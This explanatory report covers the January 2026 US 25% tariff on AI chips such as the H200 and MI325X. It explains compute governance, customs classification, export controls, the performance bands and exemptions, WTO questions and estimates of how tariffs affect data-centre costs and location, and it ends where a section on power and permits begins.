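# Tariffs on AI chips: what they can and cannot control

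## What do governments want to control about AI chips, and what does a tariff do?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as the H200 from the American company Nvidia. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, and the largest groups of the best chips, known as frontier compute, train and run the most capable models. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the strongest AI chips to China, and since January 2026 it has also charged a 25% tariff on a narrow class of them. A tariff is a tax on goods entering a country, here a percentage of their declared value. An export control forbids sending listed goods to certain places, users or uses without a licence. The two apply at different times and to different people, which explains much of what a tariff can or cannot achieve.

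### Why chips are a point of control

Compute governance means influencing how AI is developed by controlling or monitoring the chips it needs ("compute" is the field's word for computing power). Tim Hwang outlined the idea in 2018, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues developed the version that later work builds on in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They report that the computing power used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, so anyone who wants to build a frontier model has to obtain a great many.

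Whether a government can control AI chips depends on four properties that data and algorithms mostly lack.

A large cluster is hard to hide. Twenty thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips (the H200's predecessor) draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the buildings that house them are visible in satellite images. But the images don't show what the chips are computing, and a determined state could build underground.

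Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network. Nothing similar works for a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. A chip that is busy with one customer's work also cannot do another's at the same time. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that every chip exported to China is one fewer for American companies and democratic allies (CNAS, 2026). This holds as long as factories cannot keep up with orders.

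AI chips are easy to count in bulk. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes a January 2026 estimate that expresses every major AI chip in H100 equivalents. The estimate is based on financial reports and analysts' figures, so it counts what manufacturers sold but doesn't show where any particular chip is.

The last property, a supply chain of very few firms, gives a single government leverage over chips worldwide. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most AI runs on).

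The same paper lists the weaknesses in its case. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, and some narrow models may be dangerous with very little of it. Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, so copies are hard to police once they spread. A country that cannot buy foreign chips has a stronger reason to make its own. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that the leverage lasts only while chip manufacturing stays so concentrated. There is still a case for watching large clusters despite these objections, but control over chips gives influence over the most expensive AI and rather little over the rest.

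### Four different things to control

"Control over AI chips" can mean at least four things, and governments do not always separate them.

One thing governments want to control is where chips are made. The United States has only about 12% of the world's chip fabrication capacity, according to *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that a technology industry association paid for. A war or blockade around Taiwan would cut off most of the supply. This worry is the legal basis for the American tariff, because Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that the Commerce Department has found to threaten national security.

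Governments also want to control where chips are installed. A state has the most authority over chips on its own soil, where it can send inspectors or give orders to data centre operators. India and the European Commission both present domestic data centres as a matter of sovereignty. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States.

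Governments may also want to control who owns AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Who uses the chips is a separate question from who owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (90% range 1.25 to 2.19 million), but it would barely appear on a list of chip owners. The user matters most to a government worried about what a model can do, but is also the hardest of the four to observe from outside.

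Getting a data centre built on its territory does not by itself give a government control over who owns the chips or what they compute. Richardson and colleagues collected data on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their total investment value, and 56% of the value among projects with reported AI uses. A data centre in Chile with an American operator is subject to Chilean law because of its location and to American law because of its operator, and its customers may be in other countries. The 48% is a rough figure because data collection stopped in the third quarter of 2024, investment stands in for computing capacity, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value.

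### The route of one chip

Nvidia designs its chips in California and sends the designs to TSMC, which etches them onto silicon wafers, mostly in Taiwan. The high-speed memory beside the processor comes from SK hynix or Samsung, both South Korean, so part of the product has usually crossed a border before the chip is complete. In Taiwan, the processor and memory go into a single package, which goes onto a circuit board. Evertiq (2025) reports that a Foxconn executive told Nikkei Asia in June 2025 that GPU modules and boards were still mostly made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg data, reports that Asian suppliers account for about 90% of Nvidia's production costs.

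The boards then go into servers. Some servers leave Taiwan complete and enter the United States directly. The rest go through Mexico, where Taiwanese manufacturers run assembly plants, so those chips cross the Mexican border before the American one. A finished system can weigh around 1,800 kilograms, so it makes sense to do the last stage of assembly near the customer. Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose by 146% in the twelve months to June 2026, led by computer servers (S&P Global, 2026). Some of those servers probably appear in the trade statistics again when they are shipped to the United States.

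The two branches' shares of the trade change over time. In 2024 the United States imported $73 billion of goods under two server-related customs codes, about 60% from Mexico and 30% from Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware. In 2025 Taiwan was slightly ahead, with $86 billion of server exports to the United States against Mexico's $80 billion, according to CSIS. Mexico's monthly sales passed Taiwan's in May 2026, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. These figures do not all cover the same goods, and some include non-AI servers, so the direction of the shifts is more reliable than their size. Together, Taiwan and Mexico make up around half of American trade in AI-related products, according to a Federal Reserve economist's study described in Fortune (2026).

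AI chips made in American factories may still enter the country as imports. TSMC now produces Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in Phoenix, and Nvidia plans server plants with its partners in Houston and Dallas. But Tom's Hardware reports that the Arizona dies (the bare pieces of silicon) still go to Taiwan for packaging, so the packaged chips have to be imported.

A chip for a data centre in Norway or Malaysia can go there directly from Taiwan, or through another country for assembly, without entering the United States.

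### How a tariff works

When a server with eight AI chips arrives at the Texas border from Mexico, the importer, usually through a customs broker, must *classify* it by choosing a ten-digit code from the US tariff schedule. The code depends on whether the chip arrives alone or inside another product. A bare processor falls under the heading for integrated circuits, while a complete server falls under the heading for computers. The ordinary US duty on both is zero. A Section 232 tariff comes on top of the ordinary duty, through special codes that refer to the goods it covers. CSIS estimates that roughly 80% of US chip imports arrive inside other goods, so a tariff that named only bare chips would miss most of them. The importer also declares the country of origin, since some trade agreements and exemptions depend on it.

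The *declared value* is normally the price the buyer paid for the goods when they were sold for export to the United States, plus a few additions such as packing costs and certain royalties. If the server in the example cost $400,000 and a 25% tariff applies, the duty is $100,000. Customs officers examine prices between related companies more closely, because a parent firm could reduce the duty by charging its subsidiary an artificially low price.

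The *importer of record* owes the tariff. This is the owner or buyer of the goods, or a broker acting for them. A foreign factory doesn't owe the tariff merely because it made the goods. Who ultimately bears the cost depends on bargaining, since the manufacturer may cut its price or the importer may charge its customers more.

US Customs and Border Protection then releases the goods, often before receiving payment, because the importer has posted a bond. The importer pays the estimated duty within ten working days. The agency calculates the final duty commonly about ten months after entry, and can audit the paperwork for years. It checks whether the importer described the goods correctly and paid enough. Once that is settled, the owner may sell the server, move it to another state or rent it out by the hour without having to tell customs.

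Two further procedures can remove most or all of the tariff on chips that only pass through the United States. *Drawback* is the refund of import duty when goods are exported again. It normally returns 99% of the duty if the export takes place within five years, so the importer of the $400,000 server would get back $99,000. A *foreign-trade zone* is a site inside the country that counts as outside it for customs purposes. Companies can store or assemble goods there and pay duty only if the goods enter the American market. The president can close off both routes when imposing a Section 232 tariff. The steel and aluminium tariffs, for example, exclude drawback and require zone users to fix the metal's classification when it arrives, so that they can't avoid the tariff by making the metal into an untaxed product in the zone.

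### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, keeps a *control list* of goods whose export it regulates. Ansari gives the entries that matter for AI: 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for the computers that contain them. A chip's place on the list depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the numbers used

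A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by its bit length, the number of binary digits it uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise and faster to process, so multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from making a chip look weaker or stronger by quoting a different format. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. It performs half as many on 16-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. If the formats give different results, the highest figure counts. The 2023 version of the rules set the main threshold at 4,800. Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for the Chinese market with a TPP of about 2,400, to stay below it. TPP describes one chip at a time, so a buyer can still assemble a powerful cluster from many weaker chips.

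To ship a listed chip to a destination that requires a *licence*, the exporter applies to BIS and names the goods, the buyer, any intermediaries and the final user. Officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can also review the application. BIS may approve it, refuse it or attach conditions, for example on who may have access to the chips. A sale that would otherwise need no licence requires one if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the chips will serve a forbidden *end use* such as weapons development. The *Entity List* names companies and institutions, including Huawei, that may not receive controlled goods without a licence, even where other buyers in the same country can.

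The rules also apply after the first sale. If a reseller in Malaysia lawfully buys a server with H200s and then wants to send it to China, the second shipment is a *re-export* and needs an American licence, even though neither the seller nor the buyer is American and the server is outside the United States. A transfer between two companies in the same foreign country can need a licence as well. The chip doesn't have to come from an American factory either. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over certain foreign-made goods if American technology or software went into them, or into the main equipment of the factory that made them. TSMC's production relies on American tools and design software. A chip shipped from Taiwan to a data centre in the Gulf can therefore fall under American export law, although no American tariff applies to it because it never enters the United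 States.

A tariff sets a price at one border, and anyone who pays it may bring the goods in. A licence sets conditions on who may have the chip, where and for what purpose. Those conditions still apply legally when the chip is resold, but enforcing them depends on someone being able to check the end use after a sale and notice diversion, which is when a chip is moved to a buyer or place not permitted to have it after a sale that looked lawful. Ansari points out that export controls themselves provide no way to do either. A reseller who breaks a licence condition risks prison in the United States only if someone finds out. Neither instrument fits easily when a foreign customer rents the chip over a network, since no hardware moves.

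## Which AI chips does the US tariff of January 2026 cover?

President Trump signed Proclamation 11002 on 14 January 2026, and its 25% tariff took effect the next day. In practice, it covers versions of two chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It does not cover older chips or Nvidia's newer, much faster ones. Most companies that want to use either of the two covered chips in the United States can claim an exemption. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) contains the full text, including the technical annex that determines most of this.

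### The finding behind the tariff

On 1 April 2025 BIS, which also licenses chip exports, opened the investigation that Section 232 requires. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the president the report on 22 December. Section 232 is easier to use than most trade laws. The government doesn't have to show that another country closed its market or that imports injured an American industry, as the law firm White & Case explains in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

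According to the proclamation's summary of the report, the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. Radar, missiles, drones and all sixteen sectors that the government classes as critical infrastructure depend on chips. The report's narrower finding about AI chips is that importing them threatens national security when it "does not contribute to the buildout of the United States technology supply chain". *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, notes that Commerce had not released the report when the tariff began, although the statute requires a public version. Outsiders therefore could not check the reasoning at the time.

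The tariff does not fit this finding well. A tariff meant to reduce Americans' dependence on foreign-made chips should fall on the chips Americans use, but the proclamation exempts most of those. According to White & Case, the tariff was aimed at H200s and MI325Xs that stop in the United States for testing on their way to China, since Trump had already said the government would take 25% of such sales.

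The argument about dependence fits the broad tariff in the second half of Lutnick's plan better than the narrow one in the first. He recommended a narrow tariff at once, alongside negotiations with other governments, and then a broad tariff on semiconductors at a "significant" rate. With the broad tariff would come an *offset programme*, under which companies that invest in American chip production would pay less. The president has so far imposed only the narrow tariff.

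### Three customs codes and two performance bands

The tariff applies to goods under three subheadings of the US tariff schedule:

- 8471.50, processing units for computers, which includes many servers
- 8471.80, other computer units
- 8473.30, parts and accessories for computers, such as circuit boards

The three subheadings do not include the code for a bare processor, so the tariff would seem not to apply to an H200 imported as a packaged chip without a board. However, Nvidia normally sells the H200 on a module or card, or in a larger assembly. Everyone who imports goods under the three subheadings, including ordinary computer parts, has to declare whether the tariff applies.

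The product must also be, or contain, a logic chip whose performance falls within one of two bands. Both conditions of a band have to hold for the same chip:

| | Total processing performance (TPP) | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Lower band | above 14,000 and below 17,500 | above 4,500 and below 5,000 GB/s |
| Upper band | above 20,800 and below 21,100 | above 5,800 and below 6,200 GB/s |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with its memory, measured here in gigabytes per second. It matters a great deal for running large language models because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it produces text, so slow memory leaves even a fast processor idle much of the time.

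The annex calculates TPP in the same way as the export controls. For the H200 the exact result is 15,832.

The annex bases TPP on a chip's speed without *sparsity*, a technique that speeds up calculations by skipping some of the zeros in the data. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H200, but that is the speed with sparsity, which is twice as high. Anyone who used the advertised figure would get a TPP of 31,664 and wrongly conclude that the H200 was exempt. The correct TPP is 15,832, both for a single H200 and for a server with eight of them. But the importer of a server pays 25% of its whole value, including the memory, power supplies and casing.

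The next table applies the test to five chips, using the specifications that Nvidia and AMD publish. The Nvidia H100 and H200 here are the SXM versions, the modules that go into large AI servers.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within a band? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No, its memory is too slow |
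| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes, the lower band |
| AMD MI300X | 2,615 | 20,919 | 5,300 | No, its memory is too slow |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes, the upper band |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | up to 8,000 | No, it exceeds both bands |

The results for the H200 and MI325X match the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips*, which names both as examples. The H100 has exactly the same TPP as the H200 and is not covered only because its memory is slower. AMD's MI300X and MI325X differ in the same way.

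Bands this narrow can cover one version of a product but not another. The H200 NVL, a card for servers with less cooling, has the same memory bandwidth as the main H200 but runs more slowly. Nvidia's figures give it a TPP of about 13,400, just under the lower band. Customs might still treat it as covered, because the annex uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims for the integrated circuit, and the two versions share a processor design. Nvidia's GH200, which combines a similar processor with a general-purpose one, appears to fall within the lower band with the faster of its two memory options.

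### Why the newest chips owe nothing

Blackwell chips are outside the tariff's bands, so American data centres can import them without paying it and don't need the proclamation's exemption for data centres. Press coverage often gives the impression that the exemption is what lets data centres import the latest chips tariff-free. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026), for example, describes a carve-out that shields data centres from the 25% tariff. The carve-out does shield a large data centre buying H200s.

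An importer checks whether a chip falls within the performance bands before considering its intended use. A B200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000, well above the upper band's limit of 21,100, and its memory bandwidth is also too high for the band. Its TPP is the same in 4-bit mode. The importer therefore enters a B200 server under the code for goods that do not meet the technical parameters (9903.79.02) and does not need to claim the data-centre exemption (9903.79.03). A bank that installed the server in its own basement would still owe no tariff under the proclamation.

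If the president removed the data-centre exemption, large data centres would have to pay this tariff on H200s and MI325Xs, but Blackwell chips would still enter free of it. To tax Blackwell chips, he would have to raise the upper limits or write a new definition.

An H200 with memory running at 5,100 GB/s would fall outside both of the tariff's bands. By contrast, the main performance threshold in export controls is a minimum, so a manufacturer can't escape it by making a chip more powerful. The tariff doesn't specifically target the chips that matter most for frontier AI, and it was probably never meant to.

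### Which uses are exempt?

Seven exemptions apply to chips within the bands, each with its own customs code. They cover:

- US data centres
- repairs and replacements carried out in the United States
- research and development in the United States
- startups
- consumer uses outside data centres, which include gaming, workstations and cars
- civil industrial uses outside data centres, such as factory robots
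- the American public sector

The Commerce Secretary can add any other use that he decides will strengthen the American technology supply chain or the domestic manufacture of products containing semiconductors.

The tariff defines a "U.S. data center" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load dedicated to AI work. The H200 has the same maximum power rating as the H100, so 100 megawatts could run as many as 80,000 of either chip, not counting the power used for cooling. A company that puts 2,000 H200s in an ordinary commercial data center cannot use the data center exemption unless the chips are part of a much larger AI project. Because the load must be new, it is unclear whether an existing site qualifies when it replaces old equipment without drawing more power, though the exemption for replacements might cover it.

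A "startup" can be fairly large. The annex uses the definition of an "emerging growth company" in American securities law, which generally means a company with annual revenue below $1.235 billion that has been listed on a stock exchange for no more than about five years, if at all. Many young cloud companies that rent out AI chips would qualify almost regardless of how many chips are involved. The definition of research and development is also broad and includes the systematic use of knowledge to produce useful services or methods, which probably covers much of the work of training a new model.

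These exemptions leave few domestic buyers who must pay the tariff. One might be an established company that runs a finished AI model for its customers on H200s in a small data centre. Otherwise the tariff applies mainly to chips that will be re-exported, since every named exemption depends on use in the United States. Whether a chip is exempt therefore depends largely on the intended use its importer declares, and White & Case notes that the initial instructions did not specify how importers should prove that use.

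### Chips that enter and leave again

The proclamation rules out drawback, so a company that pays the tariff on a server containing H200s and then ships it abroad gets none of the money back. For chips that only pass through the United States, the tariff works much like an export tax.

The tariff also restricts foreign-trade zones, as the steel and aluminium tariffs do. Goods within the bands must enter a zone under *privileged foreign status*, which fixes their customs classification on arrival. However, the duty is due when goods enter the American market ("entry for consumption"), and goods exported directly from a zone normally don't. The annex also preserves provisions in chapter 98 of the tariff schedule, some of which let goods into the country temporarily under a bond. On the wording alone, either route might let a company test chips in the United States and export them without paying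 the duty. Customs officials would have good reason to resist this, because it would defeat the tariff's apparent purpose.

### The wider tariffs that have not arrived

The proclamation required Lutnick and the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, to report on their talks with other governments by 14 April 2026. If those talks produced no agreement within 180 days (by 13 July), the president could take other measures. Lutnick also had to update the president by 1 July on the market for chips in American data centres, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff.

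Stan reported on 27 August that the July review had not been published. Lutnick may still have met the deadline, because the proclamation requires him to inform the president, not to publish the review. But companies planning data centres could not see the evidence that a change might be based on.

*US considers sweeping new tariffs on foreign semiconductors* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that the administration was by then considering much larger tariffs, which would reach servers and consumer electronics and were intended to increase domestic production. On 2 September Lutnick said publicly that a broad semiconductor tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). He called the policy "targeted" (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026) and said companies that do not build in the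 country should expect to pay.

A tariff of this kind could apply to Blackwell servers, which the January tariff does not cover. How much their importers paid would depend on which company's investment counted toward tariff relief. A server can contain a processor made by TSMC and memory made by SK hynix, and a Taiwanese company may have assembled it in Mexico. It is unclear from Lutnick's remarks whether TSMC's factories in Arizona would qualify the whole server for relief or only some of the chips inside it.

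Some governments have already negotiated limits. Taiwan's cabinet says it has secured a zero rate for semiconductors within a quota and a rate of at most 15% for those beyond it. It says Taiwan will also get any lower rate that Washington sets for all countries. In late November, the cabinet said the United States had still not announced its wider rates, according to *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* on the Taiwanese news site United Daily News (聯合新聞網).

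### The tariffs proposed on 25 November

A separate set of proposed tariffs uses Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's earlier tariffs because they relied on an emergency powers law. Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* describes the new proposals as an attempt to rebuild those tariffs on a firmer legal basis. The January chip tariff did not rely on the emergency powers law, so the ruling did not remove it.

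On 25 November the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) determined that fourteen economies, including China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union, have too much manufacturing capacity. It proposed tariffs of 15% to 35% on their goods. The proposal would exempt chips and servers, as well as smartphones, personal computers and most chipmaking equipment, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*.

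The proposed Section 301 tariffs have two kinds of exclusion, according to Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026). Most of the notices exclude "semiconductor articles" already subject to Section 232 tariffs, and each notice also has its own list of exempt product codes. If "semiconductor articles" has the same meaning as in January, it covers only goods within the two performance bands. A Blackwell server from Taiwan would then escape the new tariff because its product code is on the exempt list, and USTR could remove that code after the public comment period without amending Proclamation 11002.

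China gets less favourable terms. The notice on China has no general exclusion for Section 232 goods, and Mint reports that Chinese technology products would face an additional tariff of up to 10%. This matters little for Nvidia's supply chain, which runs mainly through Taiwan and Mexico. USTR has not yet made a determination on Mexico.

USTR is proposing tariffs on South Korean goods partly because of the country's chip industry, yet it would exempt the chips themselves. Its case against South Korea relies heavily on government support for chip factories, and its report warns that expanding memory production could lead to a glut, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea’s chip expansion*. The exemption may be there because American data centres need the chips, or because the administration is saving them for the broader Section 232 tariff.

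### What is in force in early December 2026

The 25% tariff still applies to products within the two bands unless the importer can claim an exempt use. Neither the broader semiconductor tariff nor the November proposals are in force. USTR is accepting comments on the proposals until 5 January 2027 and will hold a hearing on 25 January. Mint reports that the deadline for a final decision is 11 March, while according to Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity* (2026), the proposed tariffs could begin as early as January.

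Importers can still owe other duties on products outside the bands. The US already charges a 50% tariff on semiconductors from China under Section 301, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR issues affirmative determination in China semiconductor Section 301 investigation* (2026). A further tariff on Chinese semiconductors is set at 0% until 23 June 2027, when it will rise to a rate USTR has not yet announced. Both tariffs apply to products of Chinese origin, so they don't normally affect a processor made by TSMC in Taiwan.

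Since 24 July, the US has also charged duties of 10% to 12.5% on goods from sixty economies, which USTR justified by those economies' failure to deal with forced labour. Mondaq's *New Forced Labor Tariffs Imposed On 60 U.S. Trading Partners* lists exclusions for goods that already pay Section 232 duties, goods that qualify under the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, and many individual products. A server's exact customs code and origin determine whether it is excluded. A court challenge to these duties is pending.

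### Does the tariff break a promise to the WTO?

The United States normally charges no duty on chips and computers because of the Information Technology Agreement of 1996. Under that agreement, it and other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised to abolish duties on a long list of technology products, including computers, their parts and semiconductors, and wrote the zero rates into their binding tariff schedules. An additional 25% duty on H200 servers exceeds the promised rate for every shipment it applies to, even though most domestic uses are exempt.

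The United States would defend the tariff under the security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods. The exception allows a government to take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each government decides for itself when the exception applies. WTO panels rejected that view in December 2022, when they ruled against the American steel and aluminium tariffs, which also rested on Section 232. The panels found that worldwide overproduction of steel and aluminium did not amount to such an emergency.

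A complaint about the chip tariff would raise a similar question. Dependence on Taiwan for military electronics is arguably a stronger security concern than a surplus of steel, but the United States would struggle to explain how a tariff that mainly falls on chips bound for China reduces that dependence. A ruling might also have little practical effect. The WTO's appeals body has not been able to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

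## Do tariffs change where data centres are built?

The January tariff has had almost no effect on where companies install AI chips, because it applies to very few of the chips going into American data centres. A broader tariff could have an effect, but it would raise the cost of building only in the United States, which would not help a government that wants AI chips under its own law. There is a stronger case that tariffs influence where chips are made. Chipmakers have promised many more American factories since the US government began threatening to tax their imports, but they were already building some with subsidies, and demand for AI chips has soared over the same period.

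### What a tariff adds to the cost

The effect of a tariff on the cost of a new data centre is the product of three numbers:

rise in building cost = tariff rate × share of the cost that is dutiable hardware × share of the duty passed on to the buyer

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, has done this sum for a 25% tariff on chips and servers with no exemption for data centres. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) takes from a market research firm the figure that computing equipment made up 78% of data-centre spending in 2024. CCIA assumes that 80% of this equipment comes from abroad, the middle of a range given by the WTO, so 62.4% of the total cost is dutiable. It also assumes that buyers bear essentially the whole duty:

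25% × 62.4% × 100% = 15.6%

The duty would add $156 million to the cost of a $1 billion data centre, or $78 million if Nvidia and the server manufacturers absorbed half the duty. The January tariff does not apply to any hardware in a data centre filled with Blackwell servers, so the increase is zero.

CCIA's assumption about buyers is reasonable while chips are scarce. Nvidia has little reason to give an American customer a discount if a customer elsewhere will pay the full price.

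The cost share is less certain. CSIS, in the brief that CCIA paid for, puts chips alone at 54% of the cost of a data centre, and an industry report described by I-Connect007 also puts them above half. If every chip came from abroad, a 25% tariff on the value of the chips alone would add 13.5% to the cost of a data centre. CSIS says the United States imports about 60% of the chips it uses, which would lower the increase to 8%. But the 60% is an average for all kinds of chips, and CCIA says the country imports more than 95% of its servers. CSIS also leaves the 60% out of its estimate that a 100% tariff would cost $1.4 trillion. Including it would reduce the estimate to about $860 billion.

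### The same server is cheaper abroad

A tariff on steel helps American steelmakers by raising the price of foreign steel, but it also raises costs for car factories that buy steel. Data centres are like the car factories because they buy the goods being taxed. Under a broad 25% tariff, a server assembled in Taiwan would cost a quarter more delivered to Ohio than to Ontario, and customers could use it over a network from either place.

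If American buyers cut their orders enough, Nvidia might lower its price worldwide. Installing chips abroad would then be cheaper than before the tariff.

This is awkward for compute governance, because any chips that moved would leave the country where American officials have the most authority over them.

The administration has so far mostly protected data-centre hardware from its own tariffs. Builders pay 50% Section 232 duties on some steel, aluminium and copper products, which affect structural steel and some cooling equipment. But CSIS reports that the administration explicitly excluded GPU boards, accelerator cards and server racks when it revised those duties in April 2026. However, Commerce officials have indicated privately that January's exemptions may not carry over to the broad tariff, according to a POLITICO report based on eight unnamed sources and relayed in Tom's Hardware's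 *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*.

Within the United States, the January tariff may slightly favour large sites because its data-centre exemption has a 100-megawatt threshold. CCIA wants the government to drop the threshold.

### What the import figures show

Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that the United States imported US$143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 "without meaningfully paying" the tariff. Hsiao attributes this to the data-centre exemption, but Blackwell servers would have entered free of the tariff even without it.

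A 25% duty on imports at that rate would come to about $72 billion a year. CCIA's separate calculation, based on planned construction, gives about $70 billion a year, assuming no projects are cancelled. The close match suggests that CCIA's estimate of the tax itself is about right, although the import category includes ordinary servers and some machines that never go to a data centre.

Almost no builders paid a tariff, so the figures cannot be used to measure how builders respond to one. The figures show only that the January measure did not stop a very large flow of hardware into the country.

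The number of machines imported is a poor guide to how much computing power is arriving. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), an October update of the June study, reports that the number of processing units imported from Mexico fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. CCIA concludes that servers have become more expensive and that a tariff would raise their price further. But some of the increase must reflect better machines, since one AI server with eight H200s can do the work of many ordinary servers from 2019.

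### How many data centres would move?

To estimate how higher costs would reduce data centre construction, CCIA divides builders into three groups and assigns each group a share of its planned spending that would be delayed beyond 2030, moved abroad or cancelled.

| Builder | Share of planned spending | Share of that spending affected | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies that pay from their own cash | 60% | 10% | 6 points |
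| Developers and AI cloud companies that rely on debt | 30% | 40% | 12 points |
| Other companies, shared data centres and projects that can easily go abroad | 10% | 20% | 2 points |

The total is $450 billion, or 20% of about $2.25 trillion in planned spending from 2026 to 2030. Averaged over those five years, it is the $90 billion a year in the study's title.

The three response rates are judgements, and more than half of the result comes from the 40% rate for companies that borrow. CCIA defends that rate by comparing the 15.6% cost increase with the 11% to 19% annual returns that investors expect from these projects. But a one-off cost increase of 15.6% does not lower an annual return by 15.6 percentage points. The loss depends on how long the equipment earns money and how much of the project is funded by debt. Borrowing can make the loss severe for shareholders, but the comparison does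 not show that 40% of the spending would be affected.

CCIA also does not estimate how much of the $450 billion would go abroad. Its study counts a Texas data centre delayed until 2031 the same as one that moves to Canada. The study is therefore better evidence that a tariff would slow American construction than that it would move construction abroad.

The figures for the wider economy need still more caution. CCIA treats each dollar of lost construction as a dollar of lost GDP, then uses a rule of thumb about growth and unemployment to convert the total into 243,000 jobs at risk. This leaves out the duty the government would collect and any other projects the builders might work on or put their money into. The October update roughly doubles the annual cost to about $180 billion and the jobs at risk to 474,000, mainly because companies now plan to spend much more. It keeps the 15.6% and offers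 no new evidence of how companies would react to tariffs.

*Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund, assumes that a 1% rise in the price of information technology reduces purchases by 1.15%. At that rate, a 15.6% price rise would reduce building by about 18%, close to CCIA's 20%. This is only a rough check, because the 1.15 is a general figure for technology products, adjusted from a study that found 1.3. Companies racing to build AI data centres may care less about price than other buyers do.

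Other estimates cover the national cost of tariffs rather than their effect on location. ITIF's *US Semiconductor Tariffs Could Reduce GDP Growth* (2025) predicts that a sustained 25% tariff on chips would slow American growth by 0.76% over ten years. CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, written before the January tariff, estimates that the tariffs then in force or proposed would add $75 billion to $100 billion to the cost of AI infrastructure over five years, the price of 15 to 20 very large data centres.

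A tariff's design could matter more than its rate. CCIA estimates that a 25% tariff would raise building costs by 15.6%. Cutting the rate to 10% would reduce that increase to 6.2%, while keeping the 25% rate but exempting servers would reduce it to 4.7%. CSIS expects a tariff that exempts companies with factories in the United States, or plans to build them, to add very little to data-centre costs, because Nvidia, TSMC and the largest cloud companies have all made such commitments. The administration says it wants something close to this, so the $90 billion estimate assumes a harsher policy than the one most likely to be adopted.

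### Power, permits and capital

A tariff is only one of the factors that affect where a data centre is built. The most important of the others is how soon a site can get electricity.

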